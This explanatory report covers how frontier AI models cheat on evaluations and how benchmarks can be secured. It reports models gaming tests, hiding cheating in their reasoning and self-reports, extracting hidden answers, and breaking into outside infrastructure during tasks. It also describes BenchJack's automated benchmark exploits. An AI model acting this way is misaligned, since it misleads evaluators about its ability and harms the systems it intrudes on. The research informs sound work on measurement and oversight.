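AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) analyses cheating on the British institute's own cybersecurity tasks. An automated monitor flagged attempted cheating by every model tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from the institute's charts, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These attempts may not have affected the scores. The institute's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing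 a capability result, and they know of no published result that cheating inflated.

The institute also tested easier ways to detect cheating than reading what the model did. Asking the model afterwards was unreliable, since models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases.

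| Audit | Test | What counts | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench | Solutions obtained by cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| CAISI | SWE-bench Verified | Solutions obtained by cheating | All runs | 0.1% lookup, 0.2% grader gaming |
| CAISI | CVE-Bench, internal version | Solutions obtained by cheating | All runs | 4.8% |
| Meerkat | Cybench | Solutions obtained by cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
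| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Cybench, 23 tasks | Passes with any sign of cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| AISI | Its own cybersecurity tasks | Attempts, successful or not | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |

### Why the figures differ so much

On Cybench, CAISI reports a cheating rate of 0.3% and Dreadnode reports 37.1%. Part of the gap arises because CAISI divides by all runs, while Dreadnode divides by successful runs only. Dreadnode's 78 cases are 15.4% of its 506 baseline runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

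The two audits also counted cheating differently. CAISI counted a run only if the model obtained its solution by cheating, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted every pass in which the model tried to cheat. Their count includes passes in which the model searched for a challenge by name, found nothing useful and then solved it properly.

The models and their tools also differed. CAISI reviewed old transcripts, many from models such as GPT-4o, and only o3 and GPT-5 had found Cybench answers online, which they had to do with general programming tools. Dreadnode mostly tested much newer models, gave them a dedicated search tool and, in the baseline, did not tell them to avoid published solutions. Some of that searching might not count as cheating under the British definition, which depends on a task's scope and written rules.

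Finally, the two groups detected cheating differently. Dreadnode's researchers found that their reviewing model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added the pattern-scanning program and set it to flag anything suspicious. CAISI improved its tool over several rounds but warns that it may still miss cases. Neither group applied both methods to the same transcripts, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributes.

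### How far cheating raised the scores

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1%, about 15 points, to cheating. Their own data suggest that cheating inflated the score by less than that. The model might have solved some tasks honestly even where its passes showed signs of cheating, and the runs with other instructions give some idea of how many.

In the second condition, the researchers told the models to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The rate of clean passes rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. In the third condition, they listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure, and the rate was 34.4%. If the rates in these two conditions are close to the models' real ability, cheating raised the baseline score by about five to seven points.

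Claude Opus 4.8 is the most striking case. It passed 19 of the 23 challenges in the baseline, 11 of them with signs of cheating, and the researchers calculate that this inflated its score by a factor of 2.4. When told not to cheat, it passed 20 with no signs of cheating, so it could apparently have solved most of the challenges it cheated on without taking shortcuts. Under the severe warning it passed only 14, again with no signs of cheating. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance, so results for single models are rough. The averages are more reliable, but they would also be too high if some cheating went unnoticed.

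Inflation of even five points matters when developers publish raw scores. Anthropic reported a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. Kouremetis and colleagues found no sign that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI had audited their published cybersecurity results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its cybersecurity scores.

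### What an exploit proves

Wang and colleagues examined benchmarks instead of transcripts. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, search it for the eight classes of flaw and build an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. It built a working exploit for all ten and reached a near-perfect score on nine without solving any tasks.

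A related demonstration, also from Berkeley, covered eight benchmarks, and its exploit agent also solved none of the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general-purpose assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use).

These findings concern the benchmarks and do not show that any model on a leaderboard used such an exploit. BenchJack's builders designed it to look for ways to cheat, whereas a model under test is given a task and often does it. On SWE-bench Verified, where an exploit can pass almost every task, CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3% of runs.

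Evidence that a ranked model cheated has to come from its transcripts, and some transcripts do contain it. Besides the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Datacurve, which attributed 18 to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, to fixes found in the version history. The exploits show that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of ability unless someone has checked how the system earned it.

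### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) could not get a usable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The test, described in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

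The model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, depended on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the four runs, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 20 hours.

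METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. This is a reasonable estimate of how much work the model delivers without cheating. It may understate what the model can do, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could on Cybench.

Discarding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The interval is wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no runs left. The estimate is likely too high if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve, since dropping those runs removes failures. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure.

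METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The independent test therefore depended partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

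### CheatBench

Unlike the audits above, which reused tests of ability, *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks built to measure how readily agents cheat. Most tasks make clear that the user expects independent work, and include a planted clue that leads to the answer. In one task, presented as a tournament round, the agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken. Data attached to the image file point to another file that contains the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the pointer.

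The researchers tested nine current agents on ten categories of task. Averaged across the categories, cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47.4%. A single agent's rate could vary widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of the office-work task but in only 2% of board games. On a matched set of tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer ones, partly because they found fewer of the clues.

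The high rates are hard to interpret because honest work cannot succeed in several of the tasks. In one, the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle by eye, but the checker rejects the true number and accepts only a planted one. The checker for a protein-design task likewise accepts only planted sequences. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and opened it in its next action. CheatBench thus partly measures what agents do when honest work keeps failing and the answer is accessible, and it provides little evidence of how often they would cheat on a task they can solve.

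But evaluators do create such situations by accident. The most serious case in AISI's analysis occurred on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. OpenAI's agents also broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

Small changes in wording can also greatly affect how often models cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier chess test whose instructions said it measured the model's ability to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do unaided. GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90% of games. When the researchers changed that sentence to refer to playing "other players", the rate fell to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. Each figure rests on only 20 games,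 but GPT-6 Astra's 75-point drop is too large to be chance.

Cheating rates also depend on the harness. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own harness and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one, averaged over the nine categories that use a harness. A cheating rate, like a score, therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, harness and instructions.

### What instructions and repairs achieve

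Telling a model not to cheat is easy and often works. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 47.4% to 2.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, and a reminder to do its own work resulted in a rate of 79.6%, slightly above the original.

Dreadnode's results are similar. The share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% in the baseline to 18.6% with the milder instruction and 8.5% with the severe one. Cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 and then to 11. Even with the severe instruction, eight of the 22 models had at least one cheated pass, and in seven cases a model mentioned the rule before breaking it. The instructions mainly reduced web searching, from 161 cases to 25. Cases of probing the test environment for answers rose slightly, from 15 to 20, but seven models that had not done this in the baseline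 now did.

Clear rules also make comparisons fairer, because without them a model that respects the unstated purpose of a task can score lower than one that doesn't. But as Phan and colleagues point out, a test with explicit prohibitions may underestimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use, where people seldom list everything it must not do. Evaluators should state the rules to get an accurate score, and also run the test without them if they want to know how the model behaves unprompted.

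Repairing the test environment is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. Wang and colleagues extended BenchJack so that it repeatedly looks for exploits and patches the flaws behind them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to less than 10%. On two of these, OSWorld and the website-use test WebArena, it reached zero within three rounds, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits, though a stronger model still might.

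SWE-bench's grader restores the original test files before marking, so the models that CAISI caught editing those files gained nothing. However, the restoration does not cover every file an agent can create, and Wang and colleagues used that gap in their exploit.

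## Whether secret or changing tests remove the incentive

Clear rules and better graders limit cheating during a test, but they don't stop a developer from training its model for the test beforehand. Evaluators commonly respond with private tests, whose items they withhold from developers, and rotating tests, whose items they regularly replace. Both make it harder to memorise answers. But the better a developer can predict the kinds of task on the test, the more it can still train its model on them.

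### The evaluation game

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A task is any measure of a model's performance, from a single question to a whole benchmark. F is the set of all possible tasks, some of which matter more to society than others. Each side knows of only part of F. The developer may know of tasks that the evaluator doesn't, such as its private safety tests, and it can't see which tasks the evaluator has.

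The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks, which may include a random draw. The developer sees both and decides what to train its model for. The evaluator then chooses the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest expected score, while the evaluator wants the highest average performance across all tasks in F, weighted by importance.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, performance on any other task has no effect on the score. Truong and colleagues prove that, whenever the evaluator doesn't know all of F, such a set can lead the developer to build a model that is worse for society than one it could have built. This can happen even if no test item leaks, because the developer can train the model on fresh examples of the announced tasks. But society would lose nothing if training for the announced tasks happened to improve all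 the others equally well.

A random draw can give the developer a reason to train for more kinds of task. Suppose there are ten equally important kinds, and a model's score on each is the square root of the share of training effort spent on it. The evaluator knows only four of the ten. If it announces them, the developer spends a quarter of its effort on each, and the model scores √0.25, or 50%, on those four and zero on the other six. Its average over all ten is 20%. If the evaluator instead draws one task in secret, and the developer thinks any of the ten kinds could come up, the developer spends a tenth of its effort on each and the model scores √0.1, or about 32%, on all of them. This lowers the published score from 50% to about 32% but raises the average over all ten from 20% to about 32%.

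The evaluator still knows only four kinds of task, so the method works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. Truong and colleagues measure the performance lost to wrong beliefs as regret, the gap between the best average performance the developer could have achieved and the performance it delivers. They show that regret is at most 4B × d, where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any one task. The distance d runs from 0, if the developer expects tasks in proportion to their importance, to 1, if its expectations and the important tasks don't overlap. Regret can never exceed B, so this bound adds no information once d reaches 0.25.

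### What repeated testing gives away

Leaderboards test models repeatedly, and each round can show the developer more of the evaluator's tasks. In the example, suppose ten draws produce only four kinds of task. If all ten kinds were equally likely, that would happen less than 2% of the time, so the developer has good reason to think the other six are not in the pool. It can then go back to training for just those four kinds.

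Truong and colleagues put a limit on the damage after t rounds:

regret ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

Here k is the number of tasks the evaluator draws and reveals in each round, so kt is the total number revealed. |F| is the number of possible tasks, and B is defined as before. The result assumes that the developer knows of every task in F and starts with beliefs that match the tasks' importance, so all the regret comes from what the developer learns.

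With 400 possible tasks and one revealed in each of ten rounds, the limit is low:

4B × 10 / (10 + 400) ≈ 0.10B

With ten tasks revealed in each round, it is eight times as high:

4B × 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.80B

The limit reaches B when kt is a third of |F|, here after 133 revealed tasks, and is uninformative beyond that point. The same argument works with a factor of 2 instead of 4, which would halve both figures and move that point to 400 tasks.

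The proof gives the developer's initial beliefs as much weight as |F| observed tasks, in this case 400. If those beliefs had the weight of only 40 tasks, revealing just one task per round would bring the limit to 0.80B after ten rounds. The slow change in the first calculation therefore depends on the developer updating its beliefs slowly.

Revealing fewer tasks also makes the score noisier. If σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, a score based on k random tasks has a standard error of about σ/√k when k is a small fraction of the evaluator's pool. The table uses σ = 0.5, the value for a model that solves half of the tasks when each is marked right or wrong.

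| Tasks revealed per round | Standard error of each score | Limit on regret after ten rounds, 400 possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.10B |
| 4 | 25 points | 0.36B |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.80B |
| 100 | 5 points | B (no guarantee) |

### Correcting the task set

An evaluator can offset the leak by changing what it tests. User complaints, incident reports and coverage reviews can reveal tasks the evaluator has missed. In the game, the evaluator moves a share ρ of its draw each round to a newly discovered gap and similar tasks. The developer's earlier observations gradually go out of date, so the developer never has more than about k/ρ useful ones. With ρ = 0.1 and one task per round, that is ten observations, and the limit on regret stays near 0.10B however long testing continues. With ten tasks per round, the limit levels off at 0.80B.

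Correction also reduces the evaluator's original bias, but slowly. If each round removes a tenth of the remaining bias (ρ = 0.1), about 35% is left after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰). Some error also persists because each correction is imprecise.

To choose k, Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to the long-run limit on regret, leaving out the factor 4B:

L(k) = σ²/k + k / (ρ|F| + k)

If ρ|F| is greater than σ², this total is lowest at:

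k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

For σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and |F| = 400, ρ|F| is 40:

k* = 0.5 × 40 / (√40 − 0.5) ≈ 3.4

The evaluator should therefore draw three or four tasks per round, which gives a total loss L of about 0.15, compared with 0.27 for one task and 0.35 for twenty.

Few leaderboards could use this answer unchanged, because a score based on three or four tasks has a standard error of 25 to 29 points. The formula weights variance and regret equally, but someone choosing between two similar models may care much more about variance. Restoring the omitted factor of 4B, with B set to 1, also lowers the best draw to about 1.6 tasks.

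Truong and colleagues tested the formula in simulations based on 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The pool had 400 tasks drawing on eight skills, and the evaluator knew only 90 tasks, which covered four of the skills. Regret kept growing without correction, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks, but with correction it peaked and then fell. The formula was less successful at picking the number of tasks. At a correction rate of 0.1 it gave 11.5 when the best number was 34, and at 0.01 it gave 9.7 when the best was 3. The researchers note that in the first case a wide range of values did almost equally well, so the error made little difference.

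The broader lesson, that an evaluator that updates its tasks quickly can safely reveal more of them, is more reliable. The worst combination is to publish every task and rarely update, which the researchers say is the default for many benchmarks. Updating is also hard. HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds every year.

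### What the developer has to believe

The theory depends heavily on the developer believing that almost anything might be on the test. In the ten-task example, a developer that correctly guesses the evaluator's four kinds of task scores 50%, while one that trains for all ten scores 32%. If both appear on the same leaderboard, the one that guessed ranks higher, and the other has a reason to copy it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot always measure what developers believe.

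Uncertainty about the test would reduce gaming more if developers disliked risk. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe an economic model in which an employer will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's results. The worker spreads effort across all the measures to avoid a bad outcome. This can work better than any scheme that discloses the weights if the worker is cautious and knows more than the employer. The developer in the evaluation game cares only about its average score, so uncertainty can change its behavior only through its beliefs about the test.

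The game also allows only one model per round and always publishes its score. A developer that can test many versions in private and publish only the best result, as some did on Chatbot Arena, benefits when the test is a small random set of tasks. A model that can solve half of all tasks has a one in eight chance of solving three tasks drawn at random. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one perfect score is 74%.

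The simulations may also exaggerate the value of secrecy because they give each model a fixed capacity, so improving one skill weakens another. If skills mostly improve together, training for a published test also helps with tasks outside it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that a single factor explained most of the differences between equally prepared models, which is consistent with skills improving together but doesn't establish it. The simulations also calculate what a rational developer would do and include no real developers, so it remains unknown whether companies train more broadly when a test is secret.

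### When changing tests stop helping

An evaluator can add tasks that current models get wrong instead of drawing new ones at random. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines whether this keeps producing better models. In each round, developers train a model on the current data, annotators find cases it gets wrong, and the organisers add those cases to the data for the next round. The researchers assume that training is imperfect, so each model may still get a share ε of the data it was trained on wrong.

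If the starting data is representative, a majority vote of the three models from the first three rounds has an error on the order of ε², where ε is the error each model is permitted. For ε = 5%, that is on the order of 0.25%. But Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds may bring no further gain. In some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds the organisers run. As failures from earlier rounds accumulate, a new model can stay within its permitted 5% while failing on cases that an earlier model handled correctly.

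The theoretical stall also appeared when the researchers simulated 100 such sequences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 50 on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The error stopped falling before it reached zero, even though a perfect score was possible. A more elaborate design, with three groups of three rounds, guarantees an error on the order of ε³ but is much harder to organise.

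This theory concerns developers who are trying to train better models, not to game a test. It doesn't contradict the finding that correction restores good incentives, but it is a warning to evaluators who look for gaps by collecting failures. Shirali and colleagues also show that when the share of randomly labelled cases exceeds ε, those cases can come to make up a large part of the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 90% of the rest. It fails 95 sound items, and its correct answers to the 50 faulty ones are also marked as failures. About a third of the items in a new benchmark built from these failures would be faulty.

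Automated systems for renewing benchmarks run the same risk. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to rewrite existing items and another to check the new answers, then keeps the versions on which a sample of models does worst. Those versions are likely to include any with a wrong answer key that the checker missed.

Generating test problems automatically can also bias a comparison between models. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to generate successive rounds of programming problems. The system looked for problems that were hard overall and produced a large gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. By the late rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 83.9%, almost the same as on the original problems, while GPT-5.4 had fallen from 58.6% to 29.3%. Because the search favoured problems that separated these two models, the result is poor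 evidence of how much better one is than the other.

### What real tests hide, and from whom

The ARC Prize Foundation protects its ARC-AGI puzzles at two levels. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private tasks and 120 semi-private ones. The foundation uses the private tasks to decide the final ranking in its competition, and only a few trusted parties can see them. The 2025 competition rules bar entries from using the internet during this test, so the best-protected tasks can't be used to test the leading commercial models, such as GPT and Claude, which run on their developers' servers.

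For those models, the foundation uses the semi-private tasks. It hides these from the public but has to send them to the developer's servers through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. Each request gives the developer the full text of the task and the model's answer. The foundation keeps the answer key, but a developer that saved the tasks could pay people to solve them or to write similar ones for training.

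ARC Prize's testing policy requires developers to agree not to keep any of this data. The foundation acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap may mean that developers have begun to fit their models to the semi-private ones. But the gap also narrows when a model approaches full marks on both sets, and in ARC-AGI-3 the semi-private tasks are easier than the public ones, so a leak would widen the gap instead.

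A developer's data rules can prevent this kind of test. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining data. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that since November enterprise customers have been able to keep prompts and responses on their own servers. That should reduce the risk from stored test items, though the model still has to process every task.

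LiveBench relies more on novelty than on lasting secrecy. Its operators update the tasks monthly from recent sources, so a model is unlikely to have seen the newest ones in training. Truong and colleagues, in their paper on private benchmarks, cite an early example of the need for fresh items. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. But new items of a familiar kind don't stop a developer from practising that kind of task, and in the evaluation game only a change in the kinds of task counts as correction.

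An unpublished test may still be available to a developer whose models it evaluates, as much of FrontierMath was to OpenAI. Epoch AI launched this set of difficult and mostly unpublished maths problems in November 2024, and the following month OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its model o3. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that a separate holdout set would remain hidden from the company so that Epoch could verify results independently.

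OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems is not evidence that it trained on them, but a developer that can see a test can also use it to choose among versions of its model or to create similar training problems, which rivals without access can't do. *Strategic Evaluation* mentions OpenAI's investment in FrontierMath as a sign that developers are well informed about new abilities. OpenAI also knew much of what the evaluator had, and a secret draw has to prevent developers from knowing this.

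The strictest response is to treat every item as used up after one test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* argues that an item has leaked as soon as an evaluator sends it to a model. It recommends competitions in which independent teams attempt new tasks during the same limited period, so that no entrant benefits from an earlier entrant's exposure to them. But a model released a month later would need new tasks, and its score would be comparable with the earlier ones only if those tasks were equally hard.

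### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secret tests are harder for outsiders to audit. BenchJack could find flaws in agent benchmarks because their workings were open to study, and a private test may have the same flaws without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders also can't judge whether the test items measure the advertised ability or whether the evaluator chose them to suit a client.

Conflicts of interest make this more serious, because some private evaluators also sell access or advice to the companies they rank. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates evaluators whose income depends on the developers they test. The gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 in one run and 0.008 in the other. This is weak evidence, since the effects are small, there were only two runs, and the researchers chose a setting that would produce the largest effect. The stronger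 argument is that outsiders cannot rule out favouritism when the items, the scoring and the reasons for both are secret.

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring thresholds secret while publishing a statement of what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, a US university admissions test, works roughly this way. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly withholds the images in its face recognition tests but publishes its protocols and results. By contrast, Scale AI reveals only broad categories for its SEAL leaderboards and keeps the datasets and scoring thresholds private.

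Publishing a test's design protects the public better than complete secrecy, but it also helps developers train for the test. A developer who reads a specification listing four kinds of task knows which four to train for, even if every question remains secret. If the evaluator named only a broad ability, such as mathematics, the developer would know less about what to train for, but outsiders would also have less to check the test against.

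## What makes a test open-ended or deployment-like

A test is open-ended if the evaluator doesn't specify in advance what counts as success, and deployment-like if its setting resembles real use. These properties can vary independently of each other and of whether the tasks stay the same. Replacing a benchmark's items regularly, as LiveBench does, therefore doesn't make it open-ended or deployment-like.

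### Combinations of the three properties

MMLU is an exam with fixed questions and an answer key. AIME differs only in having new problems every year. SWE-bench Verified also has fixed tasks, and a program marks the answers, but the tasks are bugs from real software projects. On Chatbot Arena, visitors supply both the tasks and the standard of success, so neither is fixed.

A test can also combine a real setting with a yes-or-no criterion. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish an app in Apple's App Store and counted the attempt as a success if the app appeared there.

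A test can be realistic in some ways and not in others. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares APEX-Agents with the Remote Labor Index. APEX-Agents consists of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts made up the tasks, but the agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, as an office worker might. The Remote Labor Index has more realistic tasks, because they come from real freelance projects, but a less realistic environment, because the agent gets only the files it needs.

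| Test | Tasks | What decides success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fixed | Answer key | Exam questions |
| AIME | New every year | Answer key | Exam questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixed | Software tests | Real bugs that programmers have already fixed |
| APEX-Agents | Fixed | A model with a checklist | Invented tasks among cluttered office files |
| Remote Labor Index | Fixed | Human judges | Real projects, but no client to talk to |
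| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' own prompts | Visitors' votes | Real users comparing two anonymous models |
| App Store experiment | A single task | Whether the app is published | Real accounts and a real review |

### Fixed projects, human judges

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers on Upwork had already completed for clients. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five product animations. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. The index is a fixed benchmark, with ten projects public and the other 230 private.

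The researchers first tried grading each project against its own detailed checklist. This often failed, especially in design, because work could satisfy every point and still fall short of professional standards. Human evaluators now compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, three evaluators judge each project independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

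The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. With 240 projects, that is a rise from six successes to 38. The 95% confidence interval for the newer figure is about 12% to 21%.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the harness and the budget also changed. Brand and Burnham say the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $150 for Fable 5.

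The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. Judging is difficult partly because a good-looking file can hide bad work. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge would miss without opening the 3D model.

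The Remote Labor Index is less realistic in its setting than in its tasks. The agent receives one complete brief and delivers once, without asking the client questions or getting feedback. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with other people, physical work or a long wait for results, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show that people can delegate many tasks to AI, but not that AI can take over whole jobs.

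### How benchmarks can err in both directions

The App Store experiment is what Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation, a long task in a real or loosely controlled setting that evaluators assess mainly by studying what the agent did. They argue for such tests because benchmarks can make systems look more or less capable than they are.

Besides rewarding narrow training, a benchmark can overstate ability because it leaves out many of the complications of real work. Software maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests. Optimising for a score can even make a product worse. A medical model that can answer 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest will score about 70%, but a model that indicated which questions it couldn't answer would serve doctors better.

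A benchmark can understate ability when an agent fails for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle to block bots) or a limit on how often it can use a website. In a small experiment, a person can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue, but this is impractical across hundreds of tasks. Cost also keeps benchmark tasks small. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 to have Claude write one large program, so a benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million per model.

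Whether an incidental failure should count depends on how people will use the score. A company that wants an agent to book travel unattended will lose the booking if the agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, so the lower score, which counts that failure, is accurate for that company.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore distinguish average performance from the best an agent can do with enough money and help. Suppose an agent completes a task in 10% of attempts. Its average is poor, but the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 88%:

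1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An employer would probably not rely on this agent, but if the task were publishing spam, Apple would have reason to worry, since a spammer can tolerate many failures. Kapoor and colleagues mainly want early warnings of this kind. Tasks that an agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common for agents to do.

### Five levels and five criteria

Kapoor and colleagues arrange tests of AI ability on five levels, from simple and automatic to complex and labour-intensive:

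1. Sets of questions, such as MMLU.
2. Open-ended chat benchmarks, such as WildBench and ArenaHard, which allow free-form answers but only short exchanges.
3. Agent benchmarks that check only the outcome, such as SWE-bench and WebArena.
4. Agent benchmarks whose evaluators also analyse the transcripts, such as METR's time-horizon tests.
5. Open-world evaluations.

How open-ended or deployment-like a test is depends partly on how evaluators use it. GDPval, OpenAI's set of office tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work and an outcome-only benchmark when a model grades it.

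Kapoor and colleagues use five criteria to identify the top level, open-world evaluation, and judge by the overall pattern rather than any single criterion. An open-world evaluation typically takes place in a real setting with live users or services, and has only one or a few tasks, which would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators rely mainly on close analysis of the transcript instead of an average score.

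A longer task gives evaluators more behaviour to study, but a task that takes people longer isn't always harder for an AI system. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as human working time increased.

The criteria also don't cover whether the evaluator defined success in advance, so an open-world evaluation can have a simple pass mark, as the App Store experiment did.

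### Two sandboxes and a shop

The hardest tests to classify run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic began a livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game Pokémon Red. The model won battles and advanced the story but then got stuck in one part for about 80 hours. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only that the model hadn't finished.

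Kapoor and colleagues count Claude Plays Pokémon as an open-world evaluation because it was a single long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. But their survey lists the human role as only setting up the game. If that is right, the project fails the criteria of a real setting and human intervention, and its 25 hours of play barely amount to days. The test was still revealing, but its inclusion shows how loosely the label can be applied.

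The $20,000 program was a C compiler, which translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a computer can run. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write it from scratch over two weeks in early 2026. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed 99% of a demanding standard set of tests. But the code it produced was less efficient than code from GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Once the program reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

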